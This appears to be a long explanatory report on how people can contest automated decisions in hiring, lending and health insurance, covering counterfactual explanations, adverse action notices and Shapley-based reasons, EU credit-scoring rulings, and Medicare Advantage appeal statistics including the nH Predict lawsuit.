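Even by their lower standard, Huang and Grote are pessimistic about the counterfactuals that organisations now provide. Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, so an employer could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that one more internship would have got him an interview, without mentioning that being white would have too. Checking one feature at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might accept a white man but reject a Black woman with the same record, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed. With ten such features and one alternative value for each, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

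Two of their invented cases show what a well-chosen counterfactual can do. In one, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. The pattern behind the prediction is real, since vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that often leaves people with too much iron. If he knows enough about iron and fatigue to make the connection, the counterfactual can lead him to the medical fact that might overrule the prediction, though it doesn't prove the prediction wrong.

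In the other case, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. Like the applicant on weekly pay, she could spot the error if the counterfactual gave the ratio she needed. But the bank might give her a different counterfactual, such as one about her savings, and then she would never find the error. Huang and Grote think the bank should instead ask her to confirm the data it holds.

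For errors that are harder to find, Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model their own questions, with help from case workers who know the field and have seen earlier disputes. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone who can query a model freely may be able to reconstruct it or infer private information from its answers. They accept that this makes counterfactuals much more work to provide than their supporters hoped.

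### The case for access to evidence

Stewart would make such testing a legal right. Stewart says challenges fail in five ways. A person may get no reason for the decision, or a reason she cannot check. She may have evidence but nowhere to appeal, or appeal to reviewers who follow no published standards. She may also win and find that nothing changes. Duties to explain, including lenders' duty to send notices to refused applicants, address only the first of these problems. In 126 of Stewart's 168 legal cases, the main obstacle was a lack of access to evidence.

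Stewart also checked whether challengers who received more detailed explanations won more often. In resolved cases where the challengers had evidence about how the system behaved, they won 94 percent of the time when the organisation had given a detailed explanation, 92 percent when it had given a partial one, and 94 percent when it had given none. Challengers without such evidence won 1 of 13 cases, and lost all 4 in which they had received a detailed explanation.

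As Stewart acknowledges, these figures cannot show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong case may persuade a judge to grant access. Stewart also coded all the cases alone, and counted borderline ones as having partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims, which people with strong cases are more likely to do. The sample also includes settlements and formal findings from regulators' published enforcement actions, which count as wins by definition. In six cases against online platforms, the challengers had full access and still lost, because a US law, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

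Under Stewart's proposal, a person could request access within 30 days of a decision and submit up to 50 altered versions of her case to the model version that evaluated it. Stewart imagines Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant who scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference but would not automatically have to reverse the decision.

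Maria produced her own counterfactual, so the argument of Freiesleben and colleagues still applies. If the only question were how well she would do the job, the 0.71 could be the wrong score. Her result matters because a graduation year reveals a person's age. Testing can prove more about a prediction when people enter corrected facts, as the loan applicant did when she removed someone else's debt. Employers could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, much as carmakers have done with emissions tests, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced checks.

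### Experiments on whether people challenge decisions

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of how explanations affect people's willingness to challenge a decision. Researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, and the University of Warwick asked 8,860 UK adults to accept or challenge five decisions on invented credit card applications. Two decisions were correct and three were wrongful refusals.

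Each participant saw one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the averages for past applicants. The second showed only the factors the algorithm had used, how important each was and whether it had helped or hurt the applicant. The third added sources and averages for those factors, and the fourth also stated the exact decision rule. The table gives the share of people who challenged each wrongful refusal after seeing the first explanation, and the difference from that share, in percentage points, for each of the others.

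| Error | All data | Factors used | Factors, sources and averages | The same plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False data about the applicant | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant factor ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

The type of explanation made almost no difference to judgements of the two correct decisions. When the error was false data, participants could compare the algorithm's record with the applicant's true profile, and almost all of them caught it. The other errors lay in the algorithm's logic, and people who saw more of that logic challenged it less. In one case the algorithm refused someone with an income of £180,000 purely because of past debt collections. Adding the decision rule to an otherwise identical explanation cut the share who challenged this refusal from 71 to 59 percent. Belton and colleagues speculate that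 people checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule, not whether the rule made sense. If people readily used their intuitions to criticise a model's logic, we would expect more of them to challenge the refusal after seeing the rule. People who saw the factors were also more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, although they were worse at it overall.

The trial shows that the type of explanation can affect whether people challenge a decision, at least in an experiment. Because everyone received some explanation, it can't show whether an explanation is better than none. Participants also earned money for correct answers and risked nothing by objecting. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the lender's messages, which all invited a challenge but required a "valid, appropriate reason". Participants chose a reason from a list, whereas a real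 applicant would have to write one and persuade the lender.

Other researchers have studied how explanations affect whether people think a decision is fair. Yurrita (2023) points out in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that most studies look at explanations without relating them to the right to contest a decision. Perceived fairness is a poor substitute for data on appeals, because an explanation can reassure people who ought to object. In experiments for *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020), participants considered an explanation of an algorithm's purpose fair even when the algorithm pursued that purpose by unfair means.

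Whether a challenge succeeds depends on the person who hears it. In the experiment behind *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's risk predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants overrode its recommendations more often. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. An applicant with good evidence of discrimination could therefore still lose if the reviewer has a financial reason not to look at that evidence.

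## Lending: the reasons given for a credit refusal

A borrower who is refused credit needs some idea of what counted against her before she can gather evidence of a mistake. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms to send an adverse action notice, which either states the lender's principal reasons or tells the borrower that she can ask for them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 Senate report that explained this requirement. The senators expected the notices to discourage discrimination and to teach applicants "where and how their credit status is deficient". The notices also promote accuracy, according to *Innovation spotlight*, a post by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the detailed rules.

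### From a score to a reason on the notice

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, requires the reasons to be specific. A lender can't just write that the applicant missed its qualifying score. But a scoring model produces only a number, so the lender needs a way to derive reasons from it. It usually compares the applicant with a baseline group of other applicants and works out how many points she lost on each factor relative to that group. It then looks up the factors with the largest losses in a table of reason codes, which pairs each factor with a standard phrase. Regulation B's sample form offers phrases such as "length of employment" and "unable to verify income".

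Suppose a lender sorts income and credit history into bands from 1 to 10 and calculates:

score = 5 × income band + 3 × history band

The pass mark is 45. An applicant in income band 4 and history band 2 scores 26, so the lender refuses her. The table compares her with the average of those who just passed and with the average of all applicants, most of whom pass comfortably.

| | Income | History | Score |
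|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | band 4 | band 2 | 26 |
| Applicants who just passed | band 5 | band 7 | 46 |
| All applicants | band 9 | band 5 | 60 |
| Her shortfall against those who just passed | 5 points | 15 points | 20 points |
| Her shortfall against all applicants | 25 points | 9 points | 34 points |

The main reason for refusing this applicant credit depends on which group she is compared with, even though she and the scorecard stay the same. She lost most of her points on credit history relative to applicants who just passed, but on income relative to all applicants.

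Under the official commentary to Regulation B, published as the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender may compare a refused applicant either with applicants "at or slightly above the minimum passing score" or with all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one. These examples date from 1982, and the CFPB has acknowledged that lenders may be unsure how to apply them to current AI models.

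With two factors, both would probably appear on the notice, and the baseline would affect only their order. The choice of baseline matters more in a model with hundreds of inputs. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help, so a factor that ranks third against one group and ninth against the other will appear on only one version of the notice. The averages also change with the pool of applicants. If the lender compared people with all applicants and then ran advertisements that attracted wealthier ones, low income would become a more common main reason without any change to the scorecard.

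*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that neither method measures how far the applicant was from approval. The main reason given for a refusal can therefore be a poor guide to what would have been enough for approval. If the applicant in the example raised her history to band 7, the average for people who just passed, she would score 41 and still fail. If she instead raised her income to band 8, still below the average for all applicants, she would score 46 and pass.

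### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

The losses are easy to calculate on this scorecard because the score is a sum. In more complex models, the effect of one input depends on the others. A common solution is Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Software starts from a reference record, such as an approved applicant's, and replaces its values with the refused applicant's one at a time. It records how much each replacement changes the model's output. These changes depend on the order, so the software averages each input's changes over all possible orders.

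With two inputs there are only two orders. Let x be the refused applicant's values, r the reference values and f the model's estimated probability of default. The first input's share of the difference is then

½ [f(x₁, r₂) − f(r₁, r₂)] + ½ [f(x₁, x₂) − f(r₁, x₂)]

Suppose the model predicts a 4 percent chance of default for an approved applicant with no missed payments and low card balances. A missed payment alone would raise it to 10 percent, high balances alone to 8 percent, and both together to 24 percent. The missed payment adds 6 percentage points on its own and 16 when balances are already high, so its share of the increase is the average, ½ (6 + 16) = 11 points. High balances add 4 points on their own and 14 after a missed payment, so their share is ½ (4 + 14) = 9. The two shares add up to the full increase of 20 points.

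*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes this method for adverse action notices, with a reference point chosen from records the lender would accept. On the two-factor scorecard, the method gives the same numbers as the simple subtraction, either 5 and 15 or 25 and 9, depending on the reference point. Shapley values determine how to divide the difference between two records, but the lender still has to choose the reference record.

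The problem would remain even if lenders always compared people with applicants who passed. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53 percent of her available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When they compared her with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to her worse score. When they compared her with passing applicants whose payment histories were more like hers, and who used 27 percent of their revolving credit on average, her use of revolving credit contributed most. A lender could defend using either group. People with similar payment histories are a more relevant comparison in some ways, but choosing them makes payment history look less important.

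### Overlapping inputs

A second difficulty is that credit data often contain the same fact in several forms. Suppose a missed payment lowers an applicant's score by 12 points and high card balances lower it by 8. If the missed payment is a single input, it ranks first among the reasons. But if it reaches the model through two fields that always agree and have equal weight, each field accounts for only 6 points, and the card balances rank first. With enough overlapping fields, the most damaging fact in a file could be left off the notice.

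One remedy is to group related fields before dividing the difference. Sudjianto and Burakov treat card balance, credit limit and utilization as one block, because utilization is the balance divided by the limit. Software that replaced only one of the three would be scoring a record that no applicant could have. Someone still has to decide which fields belong together and choose a phrase for the whole block. "Balances too high" and "credit limits too low" could both describe the same block, but they would lead an applicant to check different entries in her file.

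Sudjianto and Burakov also distinguish a factor's share of the score difference from how much it adds to what is known about the risk of default. In their illustration, an applicant's estimated risk is 10 percent based on everything in her record except her revolving credit, and 20 percent once those details are included. Her odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. They measure the added evidence as the natural logarithm of that factor, about 0.81. If her missed payments had already revealed the same financial trouble, the revolving credit details would add little evidence, though the model might still attribute much of her lower score to them. An accurate reason for a low score can therefore add little to what the lender already knew about the applicant's risk. Sudjianto and Burakov do not propose using this measure to choose the reasons given in notices, which have to account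 for the score.

### Tests of explanation tools on credit models

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab and Stanford professors Blattner and Spiess evaluated explainability tools from seven technology companies, along with several open-source tools, on consumer lending models. Some tools gave reliable information about what drove a model's decisions, but none was best for every regulatory task.

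More testing may not show which explanation is best, because researchers disagree about what makes an explanation accurate. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines three common tests of whether an explanation matches a model's behaviour, and proves that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. "Infidelity" measures the error in using the explanation's scores to predict how the output will change when the inputs change. "Sufficiency" checks whether the model would give nearly the same output from only the inputs the explanation names. "Comprehensiveness" checks whether the output changes when those inputs are removed.

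An explanation can be sufficient without being comprehensive. For example, a model might refuse anyone with a bankruptcy or a recent default, and an applicant might have both on her file. A notice that names only the bankruptcy is fully sufficient, because the bankruptcy alone would have led to refusal, but it is not comprehensive, because the model would still have refused her for the default. If the bankruptcy is someone else's, she could have it removed and still be refused.

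Shanklin and colleagues studied a procedure that a US bank had proposed for choosing the reasons on its notices. The procedure fixes the number of reasons and picks the inputs with the largest average Shapley contributions relative to reference records. They conclude that the law and the purpose of the notices justify some of its choices but leave others open. They also cite earlier warnings that a company with several defensible explanations can pick one that is hard to contest. For example, a lender that wanted to avoid disputes about credit files might prefer reference records that made income the top reason.

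### Errors a notice can expose

An applicant can check a reason that concerns her credit file. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires it to name the credit bureau that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy from the bureau if she asks within 60 days. If she finds a loan that isn't hers, she can dispute it. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate and must pass the dispute to the company that reported the loan. The bureau must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify.

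The notice can be very brief. According to the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", and it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A phrase like "delinquent credit obligations" gives no dates or amounts, but it leads her to a file where she can find them. The file is then as useful to her as the recorded income figure was to the applicant on weekly pay.

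An applicant who is refused credit may have to work out which of two lists of reasons to follow. When a lender uses a credit score, the FCRA requires it to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. The commentary treats these factors as separate from the reasons for the refusal, and disclosing them does not satisfy ECOA. For example, high card balances might have lowered the applicant's bureau score the most, while the lender refused the loan because she had changed jobs.

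Errors in credit files are common enough for this route to matter. The best measurement is old, from a study that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described in a report to Congress in December 2012. In it, 1,001 randomly selected consumers checked their reports from the three national bureaus with an expert's help. Of these, 26 percent found and disputed at least one error that might affect their credit score, and 21 percent had a report changed as a result. The changes altered the scores of 13 percent of the participants and moved 5.2 percent, or about a quarter of those who won a correction, into a better risk category, in which they might get cheaper loans.

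More recent figures are higher but less reliable. In 2021, 34 percent of nearly 6,000 volunteers for Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, found at least one error. Mistakes in personal details such as names and addresses were much more common than mistakes about accounts. In a similar exercise in 2024, 44 percent found an error. People who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, and nobody verified what they reported. The FTC's figures, however, could be too low, because its participants could dispute only the errors they noticed.

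In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved in their favour, and nearly 70 percent still believed that some of the information was wrong. They may have been mistaken, but a company that checks a disputed debt against its own records can easily repeat its original error.

The number of complaints cannot replace a new measurement of errors, because a real increase in errors would be hard to distinguish from an increase in mass-produced complaints. Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reported that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, and that the agency blames abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers.

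Whether a refused borrower can dispute an error through a credit bureau also depends on where the lender got the data, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains. If an incorrect rental record came from a company that the FCRA treats as a credit bureau, the borrower can get a copy and dispute it. If the lender got the record straight from her landlord, she can ask in writing what kind of information the lender relied on, but no bureau has a duty to investigate. Lenders' growing use of rent, employment and bank account data may therefore put some errors outside the usual dispute process.

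Even a successful dispute corrects only the credit file. The FCRA doesn't require the lender to reconsider the application, so the applicant usually has to ask for reconsideration or apply again.

### Errors a notice hides

The dispute process would not have helped the applicant whose weekly pay the lender recorded as monthly pay. If she had disputed the payroll company's record, the company would have confirmed that it was correct, and the lender's software would have continued to misread it.

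A notice also can't show that the model is wrong. It must give the reasons the lender actually used. The commentary's example is "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose as a reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. This rule prevents lenders from replacing a strange reason with a respectable one, which helps anyone looking for spurious correlations. But an applicant who thinks her car's age should be irrelevant has no factual error to dispute. Testing whether older cars really predict default would require the records of many borrowers.

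Errors in the table of reason codes are even harder to spot. Suppose engineers add an input to a model and every later row of the table shifts by one, so that applicants refused for high card balances are told "length of employment" instead. Most would find that reason plausible, check their employment details and find no mistake. They would notice the fault only if the reason were absurd, such as "no credit file" for someone with three mortgages. A lender that thought to look could easily find the fault by comparing a sample of notices with the model's calculations.

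Because of the limit on the number of reasons, a notice can omit a false record that decided the outcome. For example, an applicant might miss the pass mark by 5 points. Her five largest losses relative to the comparison group are 14, 11, 9, 8 and 6 points, and strengths elsewhere make up for most of them. The 6-point loss comes from someone else's late payment, wrongly recorded as hers. Without it she would have passed, but it ranks fifth, so a notice with four reasons omits it. The commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason, but a lender that ranks reasons by size could argue that the fifth was not a principal reason.

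Lenders must keep the records of a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying her of the decision, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook. An examiner or a court can therefore often see what the notice left out, but Regulation B gives the applicant no general right to see the same records.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB tried to make notices more informative with two circulars, which are policy statements addressed to the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. In Circular 2022-03, on complex algorithms, it reminded lenders that they owe applicants an explanation even if an algorithm made the decision (CU Times, *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning*, 2022). The CFPB later put a warning at the top of its *Innovation spotlight* that lenders may not use technology for which they cannot provide accurate reasons. On this view, a lender whose model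 is too complex to explain must use a different model rather than send a vague notice.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) states that lenders may not rely on the phrases on the sample form when those phrases fail to identify the real reasons accurately and specifically. The law firm Skadden (2024) objected that the circular demanded more detail than the CFPB's own forms. The circular expected lenders that judge people by their purchases to give details such as "the location of the business", and no reason on those forms is as specific. The firm had a point about consistency, but such details make errors easier to find. An applicant who reads that she shopped at a particular kind of business may know that she never did, while the phrase "purchasing history" would give her little to check.

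The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said that it would issue guidance only where necessary and where this would reduce the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, observes in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that in the notice the CFPB does not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026.

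Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because the circulars did not create that duty. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* explains that circulars impose no legal requirements on outside parties. ECOA, Regulation B and the commentary still apply, and the July 2026 amendments that removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B did not change the notice requirement. State attorneys general, other federal agencies and, under some laws, consumers can also bring cases. But lenders have lost an official statement of how the duty applies to complex models, and those that send vague notices have less reason to expect action from the CFPB.

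The CFPB also withdrew guidance on credit files, including a 2022 circular on reasonable investigation of disputes and a 2021 opinion on bureaus that match records to people by name alone. Matching by name alone can put one person's debt in another person's file. Here too, the underlying statute still requires bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy.

### Credit scores under the GDPR

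In European law, Article 15 of the GDPR lets applicants obtain the personal data a lender holds about them. Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. When a lender makes such decisions, Article 15 also lets applicants obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the lender makes the decision for a contract or with the applicant's consent, Article 22 lets the applicant contest it and obtain human intervention.

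In lending, the company that calculates a score is often not the one that refuses the loan. This separation led to the SCHUFA case, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a bank a poor score for an applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

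The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the applicant could not get an explanation from either party. The bureau would have no duty to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender would be unable to explain it because it did not know how the bureau had calculated it. The ruling places the duty on the bureau, which has the information, but its reach depends on how much weight lenders give the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. If a lender gives the score less weight, the bureau could argue that the lender is making its own decision.

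The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, decided on 27 February 2025, concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

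That suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation. If she also uses her right to see her data, she knows both what the company recorded and which records mattered. This helps her find errors in the data more than an American notice would, since that notice may state "income" without the figure. It isn't much more help with errors in the model, because the company need not reveal how accurate its predictions are for people like her.

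### The trade-secret objection

Credit bureaus defend secrecy mainly by arguing that a competitor could copy a scoring method that took years to develop, and that applicants who knew the exact weights could improve their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Both arguments are strongest against publishing the full model and weak against showing an applicant her own recorded income or a debt listed under her name. A competitor learns almost nothing from one person's file, and an applicant cannot game a score by pointing out a false entry.

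In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. An EU country cannot pass a law that generally denies access whenever trade secrets are at stake, as an Austrian provision did.

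This arrangement lets someone examine the model without publishing it. The authority could check whether the explanation matches the calculation, which an applicant cannot do with an ordinary notice. But the applicant has to pursue her request until an authority or court takes it up, and few people will do that over a €10 phone contract. The authority also needs staff who can tell a faulty model from a sound one. American lenders face this conflict less often, because a notice can satisfy Regulation B without revealing any weights, thresholds or recorded values.

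## Insurance: denials, appeals and what overturn rates show

US law gives patients the right to appeal when a health insurer refuses to pay for care, whereas refused borrowers can ask the lender to reconsider but have no general right of appeal. Some insurers must report how the appeals turn out. The most quoted figure is the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that the insurer or an outside reviewer reverses. On its own, this rate is a poor guide to how many denials are wrong.

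The fullest records come from Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Nearly everyone in these plans needs prior authorization for some services, meaning the insurer must agree to pay before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024, or 7.7 percent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

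These figures cover all denials, including those in which software played no part. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of large health insurers, 37 percent used AI for prior authorization and 44 percent for deciding claims. Fewer than a quarter told doctors and hospitals when they had used it. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) notes that there are no public data on whether AI makes these decisions better or worse.

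### What appeals reveal about all denials

Suppose every successful appeal exposes an error and every failed appeal confirms a correct denial. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, r the overturn rate and E the share of all denials that are wrong. Then

a × r ≤ E ≤ a × r + (1 − a)

The lower limit holds if the insurer was right about every denial nobody appealed, and the upper limit if it was wrong about all of them. In 2024, the appeal rate a was 0.115 and the overturn rate r was 0.807. Known errors therefore made up 9.3 percent of denials, and denials upheld on appeal another 2.2 percent. Nobody appealed the remaining 88.5 percent, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9.3 to 97.8 percent.

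An insurer gets a second opinion only on the denials that someone appealed, which is the selective labels problem again. Mello and colleagues warn that software trained on an insurer's past decisions can entrench old mistakes, because it treats past denials as correct. Even if the insurer first corrected the label on every denial it had reversed, the 88.5 percent of denials that nobody appealed would still count as correct.

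Whether someone appeals a denial depends on their health, time and help as well as the strength of their case. A confused patient who lives alone may have a better case than one whose daughter is a nurse, but be much less likely to pursue it. Mello and colleagues attribute the low number of appeals partly to letters that patients find hard to understand. The insurer seems to matter too, since the share of denials appealed in 2024 ranged from 1.6 percent at Kaiser to 19.9 percent at CVS. The denials nobody appealed may therefore have been wrong more often than the appealed ones. If they weren't, the upper limit on the share of denials that were wrong would fall from 97.8 to 80.7 percent.

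Reviewing a random sample of all denials gives a better estimate of the error rate because it includes patients who never appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did this in a 2022 report on requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers denied in June 2019. About 13 percent of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules, far below the overturn rate, which was already above 80 percent in 2019. The sample is old and fairly small.

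A high overturn rate can also draw attention to the wrong service. In June 2026 the inspector general published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, on admissions to skilled nursing facilities, where patients get short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. A companion report covered two costlier services, inpatient rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compiles the figures from both reports. The last two columns of the table were calculated from these figures using the formula above.

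| Service | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Overturn rate | Lowest possible share of denials that were wrong | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

The 95 percent overturn rate for nursing facilities made headlines. But insurers denied only 12 percent of requests for these facilities, and the denials they later reversed amounted to about 2 percent of requests. The overturn rate for long-term care hospitals was lower, at 36 percent, but reversed denials amounted to more than 8 percent of requests. Insurers were therefore about four times as likely to deny and later approve a request for a long-term care hospital as one for a nursing facility.

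### Why a reversal may not mean that the insurer made a mistake

So far every reversal has counted as an error. But KFF points out that a reversal can also mean the original request lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. The patient needed the care all along, but whoever denied the first request may have applied the rules correctly to an incomplete file. In the notation used earlier for loans, the error was in the recorded facts x̃, and retraining a model would not fix it. If missing documents explained half of the successful appeals in 2024, known mistakes by reviewers and software would fall from 9.3 to 4.6 percent of denials.

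Insurers may also overturn denials they still think were right. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. A reversal by the reviewer counts against the plan's star rating, the quality score that Medicare publishes. KFF suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals might prefer to pay for those cases rather than risk its rating. According to the American Hospital Association, overturn rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14 to 86 percent across insurers. Medical need alone can't easily explain differences that large.

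These statistics also count a partial reversal as a loss for the insurer, such as when it first approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions and then agrees to 12 on appeal. An upheld denial can also be wrong, particularly when the insurer's own staff decide the appeal. The range from 9.3 to 97.8 percent is therefore too narrow as an estimate of how often reviewers or software made a mistake.

Insurers could make overturn rates far more useful by recording why each appeal succeeded. An appeal might succeed because the insurer received a new document, a reviewer overlooked a record, or the software used an outdated coverage rule. These causes need different fixes, but overturn rates currently count them all together.

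### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known dispute about AI in health insurance concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), it compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million, then produces the estimate and a target discharge date. Such a prediction can be accurate on average and still be wrong for someone who heals slowly. Past stays are also an imperfect record of what patients needed, because some may have ended when an insurer stopped paying.

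The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at age 91. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth paid for his care in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July and then stopped. UnitedHealth wrote to him that "more inpatient days at the skilled nursing facility are not medically necessary". His family appealed without success, and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

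That letter gave the family a conclusion but no fact to check. The letter rejecting the appeal said that Lokken could feed himself and needed little help with washing, which the family could compare with his physical therapist's notes of weakness and paralysis. Getting specific reasons only after an appeal seems to be normal. UnitedHealth stated in a court filing that patients in nursing facilities receive a notice when coverage is ending, and a detailed explanation only if they appeal.

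The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. They say managers told staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted length and disciplined those who did not. They also say staff refused to show patients and doctors the tool's reports, calling them proprietary. No court has ruled on whether any of this is true.

*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) explains that the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90 percent error rate" also comes from the complaint. The plaintiffs allege that appeals reverse more than 90 percent of denials, and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. They plead the first figure "upon information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove. For the second, they cite a KFF study of Affordable Care Act (ACA) marketplace plans, a different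 kind of insurance. The inspector general's review found that Medicare Advantage patients appealed 18 percent of denied nursing facility admissions.

Even if both alleged figures were right, they would not establish an error rate. With 0.2 percent of denials appealed and 90 percent of those reversed, the share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.18 to 99.98 percent. The low appeal rate weakens the overturn rate as evidence, because the fewer patients appeal, the less we can infer about the denials that were not appealed.

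Several of the plaintiffs lost their appeals, and anyone simply counting outcomes would take those losses as proof that UnitedHealth was right. Glennette Kell, whose leg surgeons had immobilised with a metal frame, won her first appeal in September 2023, the day after UnitedHealth sent her a second denial. Two weeks after that win, the same outside reviewer rejected her next appeal, though according to the complaint she still could not walk. Her case would be counted as both an error and a correct decision.

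UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies that nH Predict makes any decisions. It says that only physicians can deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on the tool. According to the company, nurses and therapists who work as care coordinators use the tool to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose the dates on which they review whether the stay should continue. They can approve more days themselves but must refer doubtful cases to a physician. The company adds that coordinators have not used the tool for prior authorization since May 2023.

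Even if that account is accurate, the prediction could influence who loses coverage. A shorter predicted stay could lead a coordinator to schedule a review sooner, and each review gives a physician another opportunity to end the stay. Testing this would require comparing patients in similar condition whose predictions differed. How much independent judgement the physicians exercise is a separate question.

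Two official findings about insurance denials are not evidence about the nH Predict tool. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that insurers reversed 97 percent of the appealed admission denials that naviHealth had issued. But those denials date from June 2024, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for such requests a year earlier. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth adopted the contractor and its tool together, their effects on the denial rate can't be separated.

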